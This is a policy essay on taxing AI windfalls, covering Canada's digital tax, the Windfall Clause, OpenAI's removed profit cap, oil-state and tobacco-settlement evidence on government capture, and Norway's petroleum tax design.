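A country that taxes foreign companies may have to defend the tax against the companies' home government. Canada's digital services tax was 3 percent of the revenue above C$20 million a year that large technology companies earned from Canadian users through services such as advertising and online marketplaces. It applied to companies with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million and was retroactive to 2022. A company with C$1 billion a year of such Canadian revenue would have owed C$29.4 million a year.

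The first payments were due on June 30, 2025. On June 27, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of the tax. Two days later Canada announced that it would cancel the tax, and the talks resumed. The government included the repeal in a budget bill that November.

Canada's parliamentary budget office had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, about C$1.4 billion a year. Canada sells more than C$500 billion of goods a year to the United States, so even a 1 percent tariff would have collected over C$5 billion, with Canadian exporters and American importers sharing the cost. Giving up the tax was a reasonable response to such a threat. But the talks then lasted less than four months before Trump broke them off again in October over a television advertisement.

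The lobbying against the tax was mostly public. Trade associations representing companies such as Amazon, Google and Meta had opposed it for years and urged Washington to act, and Canadian business groups opposed it too. It is harder to tell how much this influenced Trump. The Biden administration had already begun a formal trade dispute over the tax in August 2024, so both Republican and Democratic administrations were willing to fight it, and a government may object to a tax that falls mainly on its own country's companies even if nobody lobbies it to do so.

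The United States also won an exemption from parts of the 15 percent global minimum tax. Under the original design, if a subsidiary paid less than 15 percent, the country where it operated could collect the shortfall. If that country didn't, the parent company's country could, and if neither did, other countries where the group did business could. In the licensing example, the subsidiary paid 5 percent on $20 billion, so the shortfall would be $2 billion.

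In 2025 Republicans in Congress drafted section 899, a retaliatory tax on investors and companies from countries whose taxes they considered unfair. In June the G7 countries agreed in principle to exempt American multinationals from parts of the minimum tax, and Congress dropped section 899 from its budget bill. The wider group of countries behind the minimum tax adopted the exemption in January 2026. The exemption is partial, although the Windfall Trust describes the minimum tax as not applying to American multinationals. The country where a subsidiary operates can still collect the shortfall, but the parent's country and third countries can no longer do so when the parent is American.

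American business groups had supported an exemption, arguing that their members already pay a US minimum tax on foreign profits. That tax averages a company's profits across countries, so high taxes in Germany can make up for low taxes in Bermuda. Businesses were less united about the section 899 tax. Foreign companies with American operations and parts of the investment industry lobbied against it because they or their clients would have had to pay it.

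Even the original minimum tax would have done little to protect a steep windfall tax. In the example, the company avoids $10 billion in windfall tax by moving $20 billion of profit abroad. If it paid the full 15 percent there, or $3 billion, it would still save $7 billion.

The two disputes matter most to countries other than the United States. If Canada or France taxed Nvidia's windfall, it would need Washington's tolerance, and the company would have a second government to lobby. No foreign government could put comparable pressure on Washington if it imposed the tax itself.

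### Why a company might sign a promise early

A Windfall Clause avoids a fight with governments because the company agrees to it. The expected cost is low while enormous profits look unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a company can enjoy better relations with its employees, customers and politicians from the day it signs, but might not owe anything substantial for decades. A company that refuses to sign might not keep the whole windfall either, because a government might tax or seize it.

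Companies have offered to share their wealth both before and after a windfall. Before Google sold shares to the public in 2004, it said it would contribute about 1 percent of its equity and profits to a charitable foundation, and it followed through in 2005. Union Minière, a Belgian company in the Congo, made its offer in 1946, after it had made a fortune from uranium for the atomic bomb. Worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a check worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused the money because accepting it would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

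Google's promise was small, so keeping it was easy. A company that owed half of each extra dollar of profit would have a much stronger reason to back out. Signing could also cost it money from the start, since investors might prefer a rival that had promised nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that this is a valid concern and suggest that signatories could donate shares instead of cash, and issue new investors other shares with a stronger claim on the profits. That would make it easier to raise money but leave less for the donations.

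### A promise between rivals

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models whether competing companies would want to join a windfall clause. In the model, companies race to build a very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a company down, so the one with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is also the chance of avoiding a disaster, in which every company gets nothing.

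If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, measures how much companies hate to lose. When e is 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster. If the companies know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of

s = Δ / e

where Δ is its lead in capability over the second company, up to a maximum s of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, s is 0.4, so there is a 60 percent chance of disaster.

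Under a Windfall Clause, the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Companies get some satisfaction from the donation whoever wins, but less than from keeping the money themselves. If d is the part of its value that they lose, the clause reduces enmity from e to

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

If the winner gives away half and d is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28 and safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The companies cut fewer corners because losing is less bad under the clause. The leader also has a higher expected payoff, up from 0.40 to 0.65, even though it gives away half the prize if it wins.

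Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company can benefit from a safer race without making the promise. This also lets a single company block the plan. In their main example, which has two companies, both gain by pledging the entire prize as long as d is no higher than about 0.4. The companies gain more by joining when the race is more dangerous.

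They conclude that companies would rarely want to leave once they learned who was ahead, although the leader would want a smaller pledge. In the example with a lead of 0.2, if the companies have pledged everything, the leader's payoff is 0.80, twice what it would be without a clause. But the leader could get 0.87 by cutting the pledge to 65 percent, the smallest pledge that makes the race completely safe.

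The model's own formulas are less reassuring when one company is far ahead. A leader with an advantage of 0.5 or more would be completely safe without the clause, so the clause would only cost it money. With the full pledge and the same values for e and d, the leader would rather have no clause whenever its advantage is above 0.4. The model spreads capabilities evenly between 0 and 2, so such a leader would emerge in 64 percent of races between two companies and 33 percent of races between five. The clause would therefore be least attractive to a dominant company, which is also the hardest to sue.

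Bova and colleagues assume in their model that the winner pays what it promised. They recognize that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, but they leave that possibility out of the payoffs.

### Who could sue, and who could change the terms

The distributor, the organization that would receive the money, is the other party to the contract and could sue a company that refused to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues think American courts would enforce the promise. If the distributor did something in return, such as running programs that publicized the company's generosity, the clause would be an ordinary contract. Even if it did nothing in return, courts often enforce pledges to charities. California and New York require someone to have acted on the pledge, but setting up an organization to receive the money should be enough.

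Shareholders could try to stop payments under a Windfall Clause by arguing that the directors had given away their money. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, they would have about three years from the signing to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on a case about a 1986 contract to charter seven ships. A shareholder sued in 1990, arguing that each payment under the contract was a new wrong, but the court held that the alleged wrong was signing the contract. Shareholders would probably be too late by the time a Windfall Clause required large payments.

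The clause could also close some of the gaps in a national tax. It could count the profits of all the company's subsidiaries, wherever they were, so the $20 billion license fee in the earlier example would make no difference. If the company sold its AI to an outsider that hadn't signed, the price would count as profit too. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that selling below full value would therefore make the shareholders worse off, but it wouldn't if they also owned the buyer, because the buyer would gain whatever the seller lost. The distributor would then have to persuade a court that the sale was a fraud or a breach of good faith.

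The public would have less legal power than the distributor, because in the United States usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving an outside group the right to monitor the distributor and sue it. To help the distributor in legal disputes with the company, they would have the company pay the distributor's legal fees and give it access to any AI that would help the company in court.

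The company and the distributor can normally still change their contract if both agree. A company that chose the distributor's managers could ask for a lower rate in a difficult year, and a friendly distributor might agree, so the company might never face a lawsuit.

A new tax could also replace the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues want to spare companies from paying both in full. But if any tax could cancel the promise, a company that owed $100 billion under the clause would have a strong reason to lobby for a tax of $5 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore let an independent body decide whether a tax was good enough to replace the promise, and the company would then try to influence that body.

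### Executives who direct the donations

Some critics of the clause worry more about who controls the money a company does pay. A chief executive usually owns only a small part of the company and can't spend its profits freely. If the clause lets executives choose the recipients, they could direct half of each additional dollar of profit. They couldn't spend it on themselves, but many rich people would rather change politics or culture than buy more luxuries. Almost any cause can claim to benefit humanity, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that American courts seem untroubled by managers who give corporate money to their "pet charities".

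Such power could also make the race more dangerous. Bova and colleagues assume that the winner and losers value donations equally, but an executive would probably much prefer her own donations to a rival's. Suppose the winner values money it gives away only 10 percent less than money it keeps, while the losers consider the winner's donations 60 percent as bad as a disaster. If half the prize is pledged, enmity rises slightly, from 0.50 to 0.53, instead of falling, and safety drops from 0.40 to 0.38.

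The objection applies less to the arrangements that O'Keefe and colleagues sketch. One is a fund run by experts from different countries, who couldn't approve grants that mainly benefited their own countries. Another is a trust for everyone alive. But a third would give AI companies seats on an oversight board. Naming the recipients in the original contract would leave executives with less to decide.

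### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind, although it was not a Windfall Clause. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a company in 2019 to raise money. It capped what investors and employees could earn and assigned everything above the cap to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in.

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company, and only board members without a financial stake could vote on payouts to investors. But OpenAI said in the announcement that it might update its "implementation as the world changes".

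OpenAI negotiated a separate profit cap with each later investor, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, and Altman said in 2021 that the caps were down to single-digit multiples of the investment. The post also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 10 times the investment would reach 62 times after ten years and 383 times after twenty. An investment that grew by less than 20 percent a year might never reach its cap.

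OpenAI removed the caps on October 28, 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business that must also pursue a stated mission. Investors had pushed for this. Half of a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI restructuring and removing the caps.

By then the company was worth about $500 billion, so the oldest caps may have been close to limiting investors' returns. If an early investor had bought in when the company was worth $3 billion, and later share sales hadn't reduced its stake, its investment would have grown to about 167 times the original amount. The nonprofit would have had a claim to everything above 100 times that amount.

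The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares in place of that claim. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the foundation's stake at 26 percent, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from the risks of AI.

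The foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. That requires growth of almost 17 percent a year. OpenAI calls the additional equity "significant" but does not give the number of shares.

Whether the foundation gained or lost depends on how valuable the company becomes. The total of the old caps isn't public, but suppose investors and employees could have received up to $1 trillion before the nonprofit got anything. The table compares the two arrangements, ignoring the warrant and any new shares.

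| Value paid out by the company | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

In this example, the foundation is better off with the shares if the company pays out less than about $1.35 trillion, and worse off if it pays out more. It gained money in the more ordinary outcomes but gave up most of the money in the extreme ones, which the cap was designed for. Mowshowitz is more critical in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, where he argues that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and gave up much of its valuable control as well.

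The public couldn't veto the change. Instead, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI told him in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

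Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, did obtain important changes. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions for accepting the revised plan. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A nonprofit committee can stop the release of a model, and the committee's chair can't sit on the company's board.

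The signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires OpenAI to give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's control or mission, or to a loss of its own right to appoint directors. Either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco. But the agreement doesn't require the state's approval for these changes, and the two sides can end it at any time by agreeing in writing. Neither state restored a limit on investors' profits.

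CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics thought the deal had many weaknesses. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. His claim overlooks the nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023. But Altman was back within five days, after most of the employees threatened to leave, which supports Weissman's broader point that legal control may give the nonprofit little power in practice.

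OpenAI's cap was easier to change than a well-designed Windfall Clause would be. The nonprofit had the most to lose from removing the cap, yet its board approved the new terms unanimously. All of its directors except the head of the safety committee were also to serve on the company's board, though OpenAI agreed to move a second director off the company's board within a year. A separate distributor with its own directors and lawyers might have refused, or at least demanded more in return, but it would still have faced the same threat that investors would take their money elsewhere.

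## When the government depends on the taxed firms

A government may go easy on AI companies even if nobody lobbies it, because restraining them costs it tax revenue. If a safety rule reduces an American company's profit by a dollar, the Treasury loses up to 21 cents in corporate tax. With a 50 percent windfall tax on top, it could lose 71 cents. The less lobbying weakens a windfall tax, the more revenue the government loses when the companies' profits fall.

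### The budget cost of a six-month halt

Suppose a government collects $5 trillion a year, roughly as much as the US federal government. After a serious accident, officials consider ordering all AI companies to take their models out of use for six months. The table assumes that the companies pay no tax during the halt and never make up the lost sales.

| | AI companies supply 2% of revenue | AI companies supply 30% of revenue |
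|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from AI companies | $100 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Revenue lost in a six-month halt | $50 billion | $750 billion |
| Loss as a share of the year's revenue | 1% | 15% |

The government could borrow $50 billion without much trouble. To replace $750 billion, the United States would have to raise payroll taxes by about 42 percent for a year, probably while the halt was hurting other businesses too.

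Officials might also tolerate more danger. Suppose the halt would prevent a 5 percent chance of a second accident. An official who compared only the lost revenue with the expected damage would order the halt in the 2 percent case if the accident would do more than $1 trillion of damage. In the 30 percent case, the damage would have to exceed $15 trillion. Few officials would reason so crudely, but a finance minister who opposed the halt would have a much stronger argument in the 30 percent case.

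The United States is much closer to 2 percent than to 30. Its corporations together will pay about $404 billion in federal tax this year, or 8 percent of the government's $5 trillion in revenue. To supply 30 percent, AI companies alone would have to pay almost four times as much as all corporations combined pay now.

### What oil states suggest

Some governments already depend on the profits of one industry, usually oil. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy used Iran to develop the idea of a rentier state, one that receives large rents from foreigners. As Smith and Waldner summarize his reasoning in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Iran's oil industry had little connection with the rest of its economy, so the government could grow without taxing its people. It therefore depended on them less, and it had money to buy off pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers condensed this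 into "no representation without taxation", a slogan that Huang and Manning apply to AI.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested part of the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries whose economies relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic five years later, even after he allowed for income, religion and how democratic they had been before. For a country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, the difference was 1.5 points on a democracy scale from 0 to 10.

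The effect was much stronger in poor countries. Ross estimated that a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points from its democracy score if its average income had been $800, but only 0.16 if it had been $8,000. He notes that large oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Comparing countries in this way can mislead if something else made some of them both reliant on oil and undemocratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2007) therefore followed countries from before they became major producers. For example, they compared Venezuela with neighboring Colombia, which was also poor and authoritarian when Venezuela found oil in 1917. They concluded that reliance on oil and minerals neither helped nor harmed democracy.

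Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the data from the 2011 version of that study and found an effect that began around 1980. Countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate from 1940 to 1980, but after 1980 those without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments nationalized oil companies or rewrote their contracts and took profits that foreign companies had kept.

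If Andersen and Ross are right that oil did little harm to democracy while private companies kept the rent, an AI windfall tax could harm democracy by moving rent from companies to the government. But they studied how dictatorships become democratic. In *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2011) found that a jump in the price of a country's main export had no effect on the political system of a democracy, though it made some autocracies harsher. Smith and Waldner think any harm from oil is largely limited to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula.

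Local studies are less reassuring about democracies. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) describes research from the United States, Brazil and Argentina in which oil money or similar windfalls helped local politicians stay in office. In Brazil, extra federal money also increased corruption and led to less educated candidates for mayor.

None of these studies measures whether governments became more lenient towards oil companies, and many of those governments owned the companies. Ross's 2001 study also counts taxes on company profits among the taxes that go with more democracy, so it can't show whether relying on five corporate taxpayers resembles relying on oil. The evidence from oil is a good reason to worry about countries with weak institutions, but it is little help in predicting how the United States would treat Nvidia.

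### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine (2025) apply the theory to AI in a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that governments build schools and reliable courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If AI does most of the work and AI companies supply most of the revenue, governments lose that reason to invest in people. They suggest tracking the sources of government revenue as a warning sign. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

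They expect AI to do more harm than oil, because oil runs out and people have to pump it. Yet one of their comparisons shows that governments with the same kind of income can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

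Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers share more when they fear losing power. Elections should create a similar fear in a democracy. Drago and Laine cite Norway as a success, but they doubt that many countries could copy it. Norway had a stable democracy and honest officials before it found oil.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) treats tax as one of several reasons governments need their citizens. Governments also need people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, and those people can refuse orders. If AI replaced them as well as the taxpayers, a government could ignore a strike or protest that would stop it today. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue but matter less.

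Both works are mainly about governments neglecting their citizens rather than favoring particular companies. *When Capital Buys Intelligence*, a forum post, makes the connection to capture, suggesting that governments could cater to AI companies to keep them profitable and paying taxes.

In these scenarios, the government depends on AI firms mostly because wages disappear, and a windfall tax is only one response. A government that refused to tax AI would have trouble paying for anything. *Position* (2026), which favors taxing tokens, accepts the comparison with oil states and concludes that legislatures should pass such a tax now, while governments still have a reason to look after workers. But passing the tax early wouldn't make a government less dependent on it later.

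### The tobacco settlement

American states have already relied on payments from an industry they were trying to restrain. In November 1998, 46 of them settled lawsuits against tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers. The other four had settled separately, according to NAAG (2021), the association of state attorneys general. Governing's *The Drag On Tobacco Bonds* puts the expected payments to the states at $246 billion over 25 years.

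Smokers could still sue for themselves. A company that appeals after losing at trial usually has to post an appeal bond, which guarantees that it can pay. Otherwise, the winner can start seizing its assets during the appeal. In 2000 a Florida jury awarded a group of smokers $145 billion in punitive damages. Without a change in the law, the companies would have needed a $164 billion bond (Rendleman 2006, *A Cap on the Defendant's Appeal Bond?*).

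That year Florida capped such bonds at $100 million, and Virginia, Georgia, Kentucky and North Carolina also passed caps. North Carolina's governor called a special session, and the legislature approved the cap by votes of 48 to 2 and 115 to 1. The legislature also urged the cigarette companies to show their gratitude by buying more local tobacco.

These states had other reasons to help. Philip Morris had its headquarters and a huge factory in Virginia, and Rendleman attributes the state's law to exaggeration, forceful lobbying and economic power. More than half of the states eventually adopted caps, partly because business groups were campaigning more broadly to limit damages.

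California's law is better evidence that the settlement money mattered. Its stated purpose is to "secure and protect the moneys" from the settlement, according to the text published by the state's tax department (CDTFA, *Section 104558*, 2024). The law caps the bond at $150 million, but only for companies that signed the settlement and their successors and affiliates.

The clearest case came in 2003, when an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and to post a $12 billion bond if it wanted to appeal. The company's top lawyer then wrote to the state attorneys general that it might not be able to make its next settlement payment, according to KFF Health News' *$12B Bond Could Affect Philip Morris Settlement Payments*. The states were expecting $2.6 billion on April 15. The Associated Press reported at the time that some states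 had already spent the money.

Governing reports that 37 states and territories asked the judge to lower the bond. In their brief, the attorneys general wrote that the bond could threaten the states' "vital interests", though they also told Philip Morris that they would sue if it missed its payment to the states (California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris' Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*). The judge cut the bond to $6.8 billion on April 14, and the company said it would pay the states on time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Slashes Philip Morris' Appeal Bond*. An appeals court rejected the lower bond, but the Illinois Supreme Court restored it and later threw out the whole judgment.

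The states could defend their caps on appeal bonds on other grounds. Higher courts overturned the huge awards in both Florida and Illinois, and a company can't easily appeal if it has to go bankrupt first. Rendleman supports some protection for that reason, though he would give judges more discretion than most of the caps allow. The head of an Ohio anti-smoking foundation told Governing that keeping Philip Morris in business also kept it under the restrictions it had accepted in the settlement.

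In 2002, 21 of the states raised their tobacco taxes, so they had not become generally friendly to tobacco. They were willing to take more of the companies' money themselves while protecting it from other claimants.

The states acted this way even though they were far less than 30 percent dependent on tobacco. It brought them $20.3 billion in 2003, when they collected roughly $550 billion in taxes. But their budgets were already short, the payment was due within weeks, and about a dozen states had borrowed against future payments. A windfall tax that pays for unemployment benefits could put the federal government in a similar position. If a court ordered an AI company to pay billions of dollars to people its model had harmed, the Treasury would have a reason to want a smaller award.

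### When the government owns shares

An equity levy ties public income to what investors expect companies to earn over decades, rather than to this year's earnings, as a profit tax does. Sanders estimates that his levy would create a fund worth about $7 trillion and pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders' AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026). If a strict new safety rule lowered AI share prices by 20 percent, the fund would lose about $1.4 trillion. If the 5 percent dividend follows the fund's value, each person's yearly payment would drop by about $200.

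Share prices could fall the day officials announced a rule, even if it didn't take effect for years, whereas revenue from a profit tax wouldn't fall until profits did.

In return, the government would get votes in the companies. Sanders wrote in June that his bill would let it block decisions that could harm Americans. The fund's commissioners might be able to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model without waiting for Congress to pass a law. But they would also be responsible for the fund, which would lose money when they blocked a release. Shares without votes would leave the public just as dependent on the share price and give it no control over the companies.

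The Trump administration has discussed a voluntary version. On June 5, 2026, Trump said he expected to meet AI companies the following week about a "partnership" in which "pieces could be given to the American public". Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, cites a report by the news site NOTUS that senior officials had already held preliminary talks with executives, including Altman. Companies would hand over some shares, and the returns would serve public purposes, perhaps as dividends to all households. Altman first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025.

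Trump said that if Americans shared in AI's success, "they're going to like it better". He may be right, which would give companies another reason to offer shares. A strict safety rule could reduce a household's AI dividend, so a company that gives away 5 percent of its stock might gain millions of allies against regulation or a larger levy. According to The Next Web, Sanders told Altman that an offer of 5 percent of profits was an attempt to buy off the public.

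David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes Sanders's plan for a different reason. He warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He fears that a government that owned AI companies would use their models to watch people, rewrite history and enforce political conformity, especially against conservatives. He has also called the plan "straight up confiscation of property", though he joked that he could almost support it as a "stupidity tax" on executives who had frightened the public about AI.

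Sacks worries about the government controlling the companies, whereas capture usually means companies controlling the government. Shared ownership could make both more likely. If officials wanted a chatbot that flattered the president and a company wanted weaker safety tests, a deal would be easier when the government already had votes in the company and stood to gain from a higher share price. Sacks's argument is much weaker against a cash tax, which gives officials no votes, or against shares that the government passes on to individual citizens.

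### Why dependence may do less harm

A government that relies on AI revenue also has a reason to learn how the companies work. To collect a windfall tax, officials need to know how much revenue each model brings in, how much computing power it uses and which subsidiary owns it. A safety agency could use much of this information, for example to notice a large training run that a company hadn't reported. American law generally keeps tax records confidential, so Congress would have to allow the tax agency to share them with the safety agency.

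The government would also want the revenue to last. Suppose an accident would close the AI industry for three years. In the earlier example, the government would lose $4.5 trillion if AI companies supplied 30 percent of its revenue and $300 billion if they supplied 2 percent. Either loss is six times the cost of a six-month halt, so the halt would save more revenue than it cost if it reduced the chance of the accident by more than about 17 percentage points. This threshold is the same at both levels of dependence because greater dependence raises the cost of the halt and the cost of the accident in the same proportion.

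A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have a financial reason to prevent a disaster that shut them down, but not to prevent a wave of AI-assisted fraud that didn't reduce their profits. Similarly, illness among smokers didn't stop the tobacco payments, but a court judgment might have. Politicians may neglect even the disaster if they expect to leave office before it happens, since halting the companies' work to prevent it would reduce tax revenue during their own term.

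A broad tax system reduces the problem more directly. If most revenue comes from wages, sales, property and companies in other industries, no single group of firms can cause a budget shortfall. Drago and Laine likewise recommend a diverse economy in which people still do valuable work. Governments can also save windfall revenue, as Norway does, instead of committing it to programs that need funding every year.

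Competition between AI companies helps too. If ten companies each supplied 3 percent of the $5 trillion, halting one of them for six months would cost the government at most $75 billion, and less if its customers moved to rivals that paid the same tax. The government could then afford to punish a careless company, though halting the whole industry for that long would still cost $750 billion.

These remedies would be least effective in the future that Drago and Laine fear. If AI did most of the work, taxes on wages would raise less, and revenue from sales taxes and from other companies' profits would depend on AI as well. Leaving AI profits untaxed wouldn't make the government independent either, because it would still need the AI companies to keep the economy running, and it would have less money to inspect them.

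## Designs that make a tax harder to capture

Norway has taken 78 percent of the profit from its oil and gas fields since 1992, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Norway upstream fiscal summary*. Australia's mining tax lasted two years. Norway's tax has probably lasted longer partly because it does little to discourage investment, which makes it harder for oil companies to argue that jobs depend on cutting it.

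### How Norway taxes oil

Oil companies in Norway pay an ordinary company tax of 22 percent on their profit, then a special tax of 71.8 percent on the rest. On $100 of profit, a company pays $22 and then $56. Norsk Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system*, an official guide, estimates the payments for 2025 at 374 billion kroner, or roughly $36 billion.

Under the special tax, a company deducts the whole cost of an investment in the year it spends the money. Like the American write-off, this deduction leaves the return on the owner's money unchanged, so the weak data center would still earn 12 percent. The state is in effect a silent partner that pays 71.8 percent of the costs and receives the same share of the income.

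A company without profits can't use a deduction right away, so Norway pays out the special-tax value of a loss in cash the following year. A company that spends $100 million on drilling and finds nothing gets $71.8 million back. The state therefore shares losses as well as profits, which it doesn't do under most windfall taxes. The system as a whole is only close to neutral, because the ordinary company tax spreads the deduction for an investment over six years and doesn't refund losses in cash.

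These refunds would be the hardest part to copy for AI. OpenAI's latest reported quarterly operating loss was about $10.9 billion, so under Norway's terms the government would owe it about $7.8 billion for that quarter. Voters who had wanted to tax AI companies would see the government paying them instead. Even Norway has had to defend its refunds for oil exploration under European state aid rules.

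An older Norwegian rule would be politically easier to adopt. Norway's *Petroleum Taxation Act* lets companies carry losses forward with interest, and requires the state to pay out the tax value of any remaining losses when a business closes. At 5 percent interest, a $10 billion loss would become a $16.3 billion deduction after ten years. The government would pay nothing until the company succeeded or shut down.

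The rate has stayed at 78 percent, but the state has made some generous concessions. In 2020, when the pandemic cut demand for oil, Norway's parliament let companies deduct 124 percent of their investments from the income subject to the special tax, then 56 percent. With the ordinary deduction, the state carried about 91 percent of a project's cost but took only 78 percent of its income. A company could spend $100 million on a project that brought in $90 million and still make about $11 million after tax. Parliament later reduced the extra deduction, but companies that submitted their plans by the end of 2022 could keep using it until production was due to start.

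### Oil fields can't move

A 78 percent tax can be neutral in Norway because companies can pump Norwegian oil only there, but the owner of a data center can choose another country. Suppose the data center that earns $40 million a year at home would earn $30 million abroad, where power costs more. After a normal return of $10 million, the rent is $30 million at home and $20 million abroad. If the home country taxes rent at 78 percent and the other country taxes it at 20 percent, the owner keeps $6.6 million of rent at home or $16 million abroad, and so builds abroad despite the higher power costs.

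A finished data center is nearly as hard to move as an oil field, but a company can build its next one elsewhere. It can also move the rights to a model without moving any equipment.

Norway has other advantages. The state owns the oil, and companies need a license to extract it. The state also owned almost 70 percent of the country's largest oil company, Statoil (now Equinor), according to *The Opportunity Costs of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Marks, 2017). Norway kept its income tax and value-added tax when the oil money arrived, so it could afford to save that money.

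The United States has some leverage because most of the leading AI companies and many of their customers are there, and customers are much harder to move than profits. A destination-based cash-flow tax would use that leverage by taxing a company's sales in a country minus its costs in that country, so a license fee paid to a foreign subsidiary wouldn't reduce the bill. But Republican leaders in Congress dropped a plan of this kind in 2017, after retailers that depended on imports campaigned against it.

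### Passing the tax before the profits arrive

A company has less reason to fight a tax it may never owe. In the first lobbying example, a company certain to owe $5 billion spends $450 million fighting the tax. If it sees only a 5 percent chance of owing the money, it spends $62 million, and the tax's chance of survival rises from 10 to 45 percent. The public might also be receptive to such a tax now. Ramzanali cites an October poll in which 64 percent of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies.

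In 1969 Alaska received $900 million for drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay, about seven times its annual budget by one account, and soon spent it all. Goldsmith's *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (2011) describes how this convinced Alaskans that they needed a savings account the legislature couldn't reach. In 1976, a year before the oil began to flow, they voted two to one to amend the state constitution and put at least a quarter of oil royalties into a permanent fund. The fund was worth $83 billion in 2025.

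An ordinary tax law is easier to repeal than a constitutional amendment, and companies can push for repeal once they know what they owe. But they would then need to get a new bill passed, and most of the energy policies that Kang followed never reached the floor of either chamber. The danger is a large budget bill, where a lower rate or a new allowance can pass among hundreds of other provisions.

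The price of acting early is that lawmakers have to guess who will earn the windfall.

### One rule for every industry

If a tax covered the rents of every industry, nobody would have to decide which of Amazon's profits come from AI. The public-choice case for such a tax goes back to Buchanan and Congleton's *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998). They argue that unchecked majorities will serve their own members at other people's expense, and that the constitution should therefore forbid majorities to treat different people and groups differently. Such a rule would prevent a legislature from singling out AI companies for a tax, and also from exempting a favored company.

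General rules also make lobbying less rewarding. If a chipmaker can lower its own tax only by lowering everyone's, it pays for the campaign and thousands of other companies share the benefit. But a broad tax has more opponents, and they can share the cost of lobbying through their existing trade associations. Even a narrow tax can unite business against it. When Alaskans voted on oil taxes in 2014, the oil companies had the support of bankers, truckers, cruise lines and more than half a dozen chambers of commerce.

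If the size threshold were so high that only five companies had to pay, the law would be general in form but would still target those five. *Tax Uniformity as a Requirement of Justice* (2020) draws on Rawls and Buchanan to defend a single rate at every level of income. A tax on all profit above a normal return, with one rate and no exemption for size, would come close to that, though it would create a lot of paperwork for small businesses.

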